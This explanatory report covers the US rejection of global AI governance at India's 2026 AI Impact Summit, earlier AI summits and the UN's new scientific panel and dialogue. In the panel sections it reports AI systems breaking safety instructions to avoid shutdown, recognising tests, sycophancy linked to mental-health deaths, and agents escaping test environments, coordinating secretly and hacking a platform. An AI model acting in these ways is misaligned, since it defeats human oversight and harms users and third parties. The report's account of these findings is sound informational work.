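# The United States' Rejection of Global AI Governance at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India

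## What was the AI Impact Summit, and how had earlier AI summits ended?

The AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and head of the US delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, warned the summit that AI is outpacing humanity's ability to understand and govern it. The United States still signed the summit's joint statement, the New Delhi Declaration, a day after Kratsios's speech.

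The signature drew notice because the United States had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. Researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attended the New Delhi summit and made this point in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The paper lists China, the European Union and every member of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, among the other endorsers. Whether the speech and the signature contradict each other depends a good deal on what kind of document a summit declaration is and what Washington had accepted at the earlier meetings.

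### Some terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of such material. The US company OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the first AI summit followed within a year. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a system at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

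A summit declaration is a joint statement that the host government negotiates with other governments and publishes with a list of those who endorse it. All the declarations in this series are voluntary. Unlike a treaty, they create no legal duties, so a government that ignores one may lose credibility with its partners but breaks no law. For example, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the notice of the member states' vote to approve the Paris text, carried the label "NBI", for non-binding instrument.

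"Global governance of AI" means the rules, institutions or shared procedures, binding or voluntary, through which many countries jointly steer AI. A speaker who rejects it may therefore object only to treaties and new international agencies, or to voluntary cooperation as well.

| Summit | Main government text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
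| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The United Kingdom started the series under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, hosting 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit aimed to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

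*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the joint text published by the British hosts, is mainly about the dangers of AI. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and worried especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They considered many of the risks "inherently international in nature" and therefore best addressed by countries together. The United States signed the declaration, but in New Delhi Kratsios would argue nearly the opposite, that AI governance must be local.

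The Bletchley summit left regulation to each country and set up no international regulator. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, accepting that these might differ with national circumstances. The practical results that British ministers reported to the UK Parliament were modest: a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a national AI Safety Institute to test models.

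South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, wanted a broader agenda than Bletchley's. He proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the values that should guide AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024), and the leaders included all three in their declaration as "interrelated goals".

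On frontier AI, though, the Seoul texts, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are more detailed than the Bletchley one. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. The ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and to have proposals ready before the next summit. The leaders annexed a statement of intent to build an international network for the science of AI safety.

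In the leaders' declaration, the United States, then under the Biden administration, and the other signatories said they aimed to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance through the UN and its bodies, the G7, the G20 and several other organisations.

### Paris: Vance's speech and two refusals

France held the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron used it to present France as Europe's leader in AI. The official text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, focuses on access, jobs, energy and the public interest. The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study how AI affects employment. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, they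 praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. The text does not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

The statement lists "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance" among its priorities. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

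Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He opened his speech (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*) by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice for other countries, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias, that nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship, and that the administration would favour a path for AI that created jobs for American workers.

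Vance aimed much of the rest of his speech at Europe. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content, made US companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's data protection law loaded small firms with endless compliance costs. Responding to reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, he said America "cannot and will not accept that". His best-known line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", The Daily Signal reported. He also warned about China without naming it. He said countries that bought cheap technology from authoritarian regimes were chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master", according to *US, UK decline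 to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW.

Vance told the audience that trust between countries needed "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI technology instead of strangling it. That position was milder, at least in its wording, than the one Kratsios took a year later.

Vance left after speaking, before Macron's closing address, and the United States did not sign. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that Washington declined to give an official reason. In the Financial Times report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was present for the negotiations said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentioned reports that the United States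 had questioned the words "sustainable and inclusive AI".

Both accounts are plausible, and both are second-hand. But the disputed language was similar to what the United States had accepted nine months earlier in Seoul, where it signed a declaration that supported work on AI governance through the UN, promoted gender and linguistic diversity, and called for environmentally sustainable development of AI. The Paris text put more weight on these things and tied them to specific UN bodies, which may have mattered, but the US position had probably changed more than the text had. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration.

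The British refusal is better documented and harder to interpret. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A minister repeated this in a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had agreed with much of the text and that its planned AI legislation must fit "a broader global approach to AI security" (Twycross, 2025). By this account, the United Kingdom wanted more substance on global governance, whereas the United States wanted less, if the official in the negotiations was right.

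Some doubted the British government's explanation that the statement was too thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. A person close to the government had told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was too thin. Scholars in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* thought Britain refused partly because it wanted to stay aligned with Washington. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The government's written reasons stayed the same for five months, but they cannot show whether Britain would have signed if the United States had.

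Some people who wanted stronger action on AI risk disliked the statement too. CSIS noted that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, asked countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New Delhi: "impact"

At the close of the Paris meeting, the French presidency announced that India would host the next one. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had just called in Paris for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards", Hallam reported. The United States would denounce global governance at the summit in his country.

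By then the name of the event had changed from safety to action, and India changed it to impact. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) called the name changes "clearly a positive development" and credited Vance with trying to turn the conversation towards opportunity, though he doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". The official texts suggest that the change was more substantial than he thought. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, points out that the New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI, which governments had written about at length at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

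India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its stated goal was to turn the discussion towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, and the organisers grouped the programme under the headings of people, planet and progress. Many sessions covered how to use AI in farming, health care and finance. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* described the theme as countries adapting powerful AI to their own needs and industries. India also had diplomatic and commercial aims. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that India was the country most confidently rejecting the picture of AI as a race between the United States and China. The Indian government announced infrastructure investment pledges of more than $250 billion during the week.

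The summit was much larger than Bletchley's. Delegates came from over 100 countries and included more than 20 heads of state. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended. India opened the event to some 300,000 people, whereas the British had held a closed meeting. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. An exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors ran alongside the talks, and turnout was so high that the organisers added a day after the planned finish on 20 February.

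All this made the summit look like a trade fair, and the Brookings researchers called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Other commentators objected that company chiefs had their own high-level round table while trade unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform. The week did favour companies, as these critics said, but it also included policy work. One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and Bengio came to present the second International AI Safety Report, the successor to the study that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

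India was also collecting signatures for the summit's declaration. On 20 February its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus on the declaration" and that he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. Kratsios gave his speech the same day, while countries could still sign. The US news site Common Dreams concluded from the speech that the United States would apparently not sign, as it had not in Paris.

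## What did the United States say in New Delhi, and what did it reject?

Kratsios addressed the summit's plenary session for governments. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a summary of the day, lists the senior officials who came with him: Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India. Kratsios rejected global governance in only a few sentences and spent most of the speech on American AI and how other countries could get it. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) saw the speech as a shift from diplomacy to industrial policy and commercial partnerships.

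Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February. AFP's dispatch that day, published by SpaceDaily as *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), reported that he "said Friday" that the United States rejected global governance. MLex's *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the same date for the official text. Some accounts, such as the Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), put the speech on the 19th. The White House's copy doesn't give the day, but AFP and MLex are more reliable because they published on the day of the speech. Modi had spoken on the 19th, which may explain the confusion.

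### The argument of the speech

Kratsios began with the strength of American AI and Washington's willingness to sell more of it abroad. He said that the country's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms were outside the United States. He also reminded his hosts that President Trump had repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", a January 2025 scheme for controlling exports of advanced AI chips, which had put India in what Kratsios called "a supposed second tier".

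"Too many international forums", Kratsios said, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and the one he named was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This was an odd target, because the Dialogue had barely started by February 2026. Its first full session, in Geneva, was still five months away. It had held only an opening meeting in New York the previous September, where delegates debated both the risks and the promise of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Kratsios did not say whether the United States would attend the Geneva session.

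He said fear had kept the world from making proper use of nuclear power for decades and could do the same with AI. He objected to basing policy on "speculative risks". He also said that preoccupations such as climate or equity became excuses for centralised management, which made the use of AI for "tyrannical control" more likely.

He wanted governments to address the slow adoption of AI. In the United States, he attributed this mainly to too little public trust in AI and companies' uncertainty about future rules. He later discussed other countries, which were also short of money and technical skill.

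Kratsios then argued that AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs and governance should serve those needs. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that the technology could not improve people's lives under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He told other governments that they could put AI to work for their people without joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He said they also did not need heavy regulation or to try to build every layer of the AI stack at home, from energy and chips to models and applications.

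Kratsios never defined "global governance", which caused much of the later disagreement about what he meant. In the speech, he rejected it on behalf of the United States and gave other countries milder advice. In its summary, the White House made the rejection sound more like an instruction to others, writing that he "called for firmly rejecting attempts at global governance".

### The rules he accepted

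Kratsios accepted some regulation. He said that policy frameworks to safeguard the public interest, whether regulatory or not, were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". He said the administration was supporting legislators as they wrote a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers. He preferred updating existing law to create predictable rules for particular sectors and uses. Under this approach, a medical regulator might deal with software that reads X-rays and a transport regulator with driverless cars, without one AI law for both.

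He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department, would help develop secure standards that let different companies' agents work together.

Kratsios seems to have meant "national" when he said "local". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), two critics of the administration, pointed out in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'* that the White House had moved to stop US states from making their own AI rules. It is also unclear how much freedom he would leave other countries to regulate AI. He spoke warmly of "sovereign policies" in New Delhi, and a country that passed a strict AI law would be governing locally. But Vance had said in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the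 screws" on its technology companies, so a strict law that mainly affected those companies could still cause a dispute with Washington.

Kratsios's list of things to protect, from children to intellectual property, shows that he thought AI needed safeguards. He disagreed with Guterres about who should set them. Guterres spoke the same day of "smarter, risk-based guardrails", meaning limits and safeguards on how AI is built or used, according to the AFP report that ran as The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). Kratsios did not use the word "guardrails", but he did not reject the idea. The two men's remarks appeared side by side in the news, which makes it easy to mistake their disagreement for a debate about whether AI needs safeguards at all.

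The Brookings researchers misquoted Kratsios as calling regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", and took this as one sign that Washington might be open to voluntary international cooperation. In the White House text, he calls the frameworks "necessary" and uses "necessity" in another passage, where he says that strategic autonomy combined with rapid adoption of AI is "a necessity for independent nations". The misquotation matters less than the context. Kratsios introduced the passage on frameworks as being about "the American context", so he was supporting American law, which isn't evidence either way about international cooperation. The researchers' other evidence, the signature on the declaration, is much better.

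### The same position in 2025

Kratsios began his rejection with "As the Trump Administration has now said many times". Officials had criticised international AI governance before, but their language had hardened over the previous seven months.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of excerpts from the plan annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes the passage. The administration names the UN, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, among the bodies that had proposed frameworks or strategies for AI. It says that it supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI, but complains that "too many of these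 efforts" had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies.

The phrase "too many" is weaker than "totally". Michael Depp, one of the CNAS researchers, thought the passage effectively restated the existing US position in a different tone, since Washington had long been sceptical of enforceable AI rules from bodies like the UN. He called it "a rhetorical doubling down" and noted that the United States had itself proposed vague codes of conduct, including a political declaration on the military use of AI.

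Other parts of the plan do call for shared international rules. The administration wanted allies to adopt export controls on AI technology that matched the American ones, and it was prepared to use secondary tariffs, which penalise third countries, to make them comply. It also wanted other countries to screen orders of synthetic DNA, so that nobody could use AI and purchased DNA to make a dangerous pathogen. Unlike in the UN's approach, Washington would choose the partners and largely write the rules.

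Kratsios took up the theme on 5 August 2025 in Incheon, South Korea, before ministers from APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. He offered them a choice between the European model of "fear and overregulation" and a deal to buy American technology. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) said that progress lay in things such as political freedom and "sovereignty and independence, not global governance and technocratic control". He would draw the same contrast between sovereignty and global governance in New Delhi, but in Incheon he drew it only in passing, near the end of a speech promoting American technology.

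The closest precedent for the US statement in New Delhi came at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. South Korea had called a debate on AI and international security, and Guterres opened it by asking for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a legally binding ban on weapons that kill without human control. A Chinese vice minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI. Kratsios spoke next and replied that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of the technology, in the wording published by Axios (2025) and the Arms Control Association.

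The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and its press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, both have "centralized control in global governance", with "in" instead of "and". That wording would mean Kratsios objected to centralised control and perhaps to nothing else, whereas "and" would mean he also objected to global governance. Neither UN text is an official record, and a listener could easily confuse the two words. His remarks in New Delhi make "and" more likely, though they cannot prove what he said five months earlier.

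Even with "and", the September sentence is narrower than the February one, because in New York he rejected the efforts of "international bodies" to take control. In New Delhi he rejected "global governance of AI" without saying by whom, which on its face includes arrangements between governments that involve no international body. But he presented the line as a repetition and followed it immediately with the familiar complaint about bureaucracies and centralised control, so he may have meant only to shorten it.

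Kratsios was also more willing to talk about dangers in September than in New Delhi, where he spoke only of "speculative risks". He told the Security Council that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and strengthen systems of political control, and said that American national security systems would meet US legal standards for privacy and civil liberties. But he dismissed "so-called existential risk", the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as an ideological fixation. The CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* connects this dismissal with his view of governance, saying that the administration doubted AI posed risks large enough to merit global rules.

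Reacting to Kratsios's September speech, the Arms Control Association wrote that he "eschewed any sort of international oversight", and Axios warned that the United States might not join any global agreement on handling AI disasters. Both are reasonable predictions, but they go beyond what he said. He had not discussed what the United States would do in an emergency, or whether it might accept oversight it had helped design.

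In Washington in June 2026, after the summit, Helberg again rejected the idea of a global governance framework, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### What the wording covers

Since Kratsios left the term undefined, the best way to find out what he ruled out is to try his words on particular arrangements.

Kratsios plainly excluded an international inspectorate with powers to enter data centres or examine AI models, because it would be a bureaucracy with central control over what countries and companies do. Bengio had told the Security Council in September that countries might not trust one another to keep an AI agreement and would need ways to verify it, as they had with nuclear weapons. Nothing in Kratsios's speeches suggests that he would accept an international agency for this purpose. It is less clear whether he would reject two governments checking on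 each other directly, which he did not discuss.

The US position also rules out a binding treaty with common rules for AI, at least for civilian uses. Such a treaty would not need a central authority, since each country could enforce it through its own courts and regulators, so the September wording arguably allowed one. That reading is hard to support from the February speech in New Delhi, in which governance "must be local" and countries should not sacrifice self-determination. The position on weapons is less clear, because the February speech is about economic uses of AI and Kratsios gave no direct answer in September to Guterres's call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

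Kratsios did not mention the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN had just confirmed, so it is unclear from his speech whether he would object to it. The panel only assesses evidence and cannot control anybody. But the Global Dialogue, where governments meet to talk, has no powers either, and he attacked it for spreading fear. He could make the same complaint about the panel if its reports dwelt on risks.

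The American position on technical standards depends on who writes them and whether they are compulsory. Kratsios said that the United States wanted an AI ecosystem that worked with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". He was describing the American offer to other countries, and calling the phrase a policy on standards bodies would read too much into it. The Action Plan says that the United States must drive the adoption of American standards "throughout the world". Kratsios evidently had no objection to a global standard that companies wrote and customers chose, but one that a UN agency made compulsory would be the centralised control he objected to. Standards that governments and companies negotiate inside international bodies fall between these two cases, and the administration's worry about Chinese influence in those bodies is as much a reason to take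 part as to leave.

It is hardest to tell whether the United States also rejected voluntary declarations. They leave each country free to decide for itself, so the objection about self-determination does not apply. But the other half of the same sentence, about "purely symbolic" efforts, could describe them, and the Action Plan had criticized vague codes of conduct. Yet the first Trump administration had worked with allies to establish the OECD AI Principles, a voluntary framework that more than 50 countries have since endorsed, as Hickok and Rotenberg recalled. And on the afternoon of 20 February, the day of the speech, the United States and India released a joint statement promising to pursue "a global approach to AI" friendly to entrepreneurs and making pledges about their regulatory regimes, The Star reported. Kratsios evidently did not oppose every shared text about how to regulate AI,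 at least when it involved only one partner and a message he supported.

He also left room for the United States to join symbolic efforts, since he said only that governments did not have to. Even so, his speech on Friday gave little reason to expect that the United States would sign on Saturday. Common Dreams reasonably concluded from the speech that Washington would stay out, but the United States did sign.

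## What were Guterres and the United Nations proposing?

In New Delhi, Guterres spoke at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February and at a side event on science and AI governance on 20 February, the same day Kratsios spoke. His best-known warning comes from the side event, but he made most of his concrete proposals at the opening.

### The two speeches

In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres said that neither a small group of countries nor "a few billionaires" should decide the future of AI. He pointed to two bodies the UN General Assembly had created in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He wanted "guardrails that preserve human agency, human oversight – and human accountability", and hoped that countries would use the Dialogue to agree on common safety measures.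 He argued that common measures would help businesses as well as regulators, because compatible rules make cross-border trade easier.

He also called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He described the sum as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. Still, the amount is small by the industry's standards. The 2026 spending plans of four American companies, which Kratsios cited the next day, totalled more than 200 times as much.

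The side event focused more on why governments needed better evidence. Guterres said there that AI innovation was moving "at the speed of light", too fast for humanity to understand it fully, "let alone govern it", according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*. He also called for "less hype, less fear" and said that governance guided by science was not a brake on progress, according to an AFP report published by Arab News as *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). Kratsios complained the same day about international forums that spread fear, so the two men were closer on this point than the headlines suggested.

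Kratsios and Guterres disagreed much more about whether countries should govern AI separately. Kratsios thought governance must be local. Guterres warned that "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins", and that regions would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety. He did not ask for a single world law on AI, and the baseline he described at the side event was mostly technical, consisting of shared analysis of what AI does and standards that countries could align.

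Guterres made one demand that would require some kind of law. He wanted "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", for example in justice, health care and credit, and for people to be able to challenge such decisions and get answers. No UN body can impose these requirements on a court or a bank, so national governments would have to do it.

The Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres had said at the opening ceremony that it would be in July, but UN News wrongly gave the date as May.

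### How the UN Panel works

The Panel, the Dialogue and the Fund all originated with an expert advisory body that Guterres had convened. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). It also recommended a small AI office at the UN, as Guterres noted in a United Nations statement welcoming the report. Governments agreed to the Panel and the Dialogue later that month in the Global Digital Compact, a voluntary agreement on digital technology.

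The Compact left the details open. The General Assembly settled them on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The Assembly can create UN bodies by resolution, but it cannot impose AI rules on member states that way. Binding rules would need a treaty, which binds only the countries that join it.

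The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, invite candidates through an open call and recommend 40 members. He had to consider expertise, region, gender, different levels of technological development and governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres sent his list in February 2026 to the Assembly, which appointed all 40 for three years.

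The members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. Two are from the United States (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer) and two are from China (Haitao Song and Jian Wang). The members elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

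The Panel's job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and to publish one summary report a year, with shorter briefs on particular themes as needed. The Assembly required the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments, for example, that tests of AI models are unreliable, but it should not tell them to pass a law about it. Its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Military AI is outside the mandates of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

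The Panel has no legal power over states or companies. It cannot demand data from a developer, inspect a data centre or oblige a government to respond to its findings. UN News (2026) accurately described its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

AFP wrote that the Panel aimed to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. The two do similar work, but governments have much less say in the AI body. Governments are the members of the IPCC and approve the main summaries of its reports line by line, in a cycle that takes several years. The AI Panel decides for itself what to publish and reports every year, so it can move faster and write more freely. But governments can dismiss its findings more easily, because they have not approved them as they do the IPCC's summaries.

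### What the Panel reported

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report described large benefits as well as risks (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). More than three million researchers were using the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, and radiologists had used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. Over a billion people were using conversational AI every week, though adoption was much lower in poorer countries.

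The Panel found that AI agents were improving quickly. According to one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. But the Panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results harder to trust.

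The Panel also documented harms that had already happened. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were circulating more often. Researchers had linked sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right, to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Criminals had used AI to help with cyberattacks.

The Panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, and that most countries lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. This supports Guterres's complaint that a handful of countries were deciding for everyone. The Panel also found that dozens of governance instruments already existed, but that they were fragmented and their effectiveness was rarely measured. Guterres could take this as a reason for more coordination,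 but a sceptic could equally take it as a reason not to add more rules of unknown value.

The Panel called the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Kratsios had objected in New Delhi to policy based on "speculative risks". The dilemma means that waiting for firm evidence has a downside too, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about any particular risk.

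The members broadly agreed on the report, and none had to endorse every point. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution paper, that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work. The co-chairs were less restrained in the press release that accompanied the report (United Nations, 2026), in which Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

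At the launch, Guterres said that the more AI advanced "without shared rules", the less say governments and people would have in the outcome, and he told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). The Panel more or less kept to its mandate, but within hours Guterres used its findings to argue for rules. People who worry about where the Panel might lead will probably give that more weight than the mandate.

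In September the Panel published a brief on AI agents. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how a swarm of agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

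### The Global Dialogue and the Geneva meeting

The General Assembly set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and to share good practice. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack skills or computing power, human rights, open-source software, and whether different countries' approaches to governance can work together. The last topic assumes that countries' approaches will continue to differ. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

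It has no more legal power than the Panel. The Assembly gave it no authority to pass rules, settle disputes or check whether countries do what they say.

El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired the 2026 session. They spent six months consulting governments and other groups, including at a meeting on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank building capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first.

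Guterres told the Geneva audience on 6 July that 193 nations, the UN's entire membership, were taking part. The UN later counted delegations from 163 countries, according to its page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which is still far more than attended any of the AI summits. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers. The United States took part at working level.

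In his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Guterres went further than he had in New Delhi. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and said that systems with global reach "must meet standards worthy of global trust". He did not say who would set those standards or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

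He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies. Companies would agree to release systems that children can use only after child-specific safety tests and with independent oversight. They would not allow their AI to generate sexual images of children, and would detect, report and remove any that appeared. If a child was in distress, their systems would have to stop and connect the child to human help. He also wanted AI companies to disclose their water use, land use and carbon emissions, and to power all data centres with renewable energy by 2030. Both proposals were appeals, and the UN would not penalise companies that ignored them.

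The outcome of the two days was modest. The co-chairs listed four "areas of emerging convergence" in their summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI is promising for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity, which takes more than access to AI tools.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
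- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together.

None of these takes up Guterres's common baselines for frontier systems. This fits the consultation, in which governments cared most about capacity. The summary is only the co-chairs' account of what they heard and commits no government to anything. At a Brookings forum later in July, some participants thought the Geneva meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

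The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Assembly has told them to hold negotiations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This is a harder task than their predecessors had, because governments did not have to reach such an agreement in Geneva. The understandings would not be binding, but they would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

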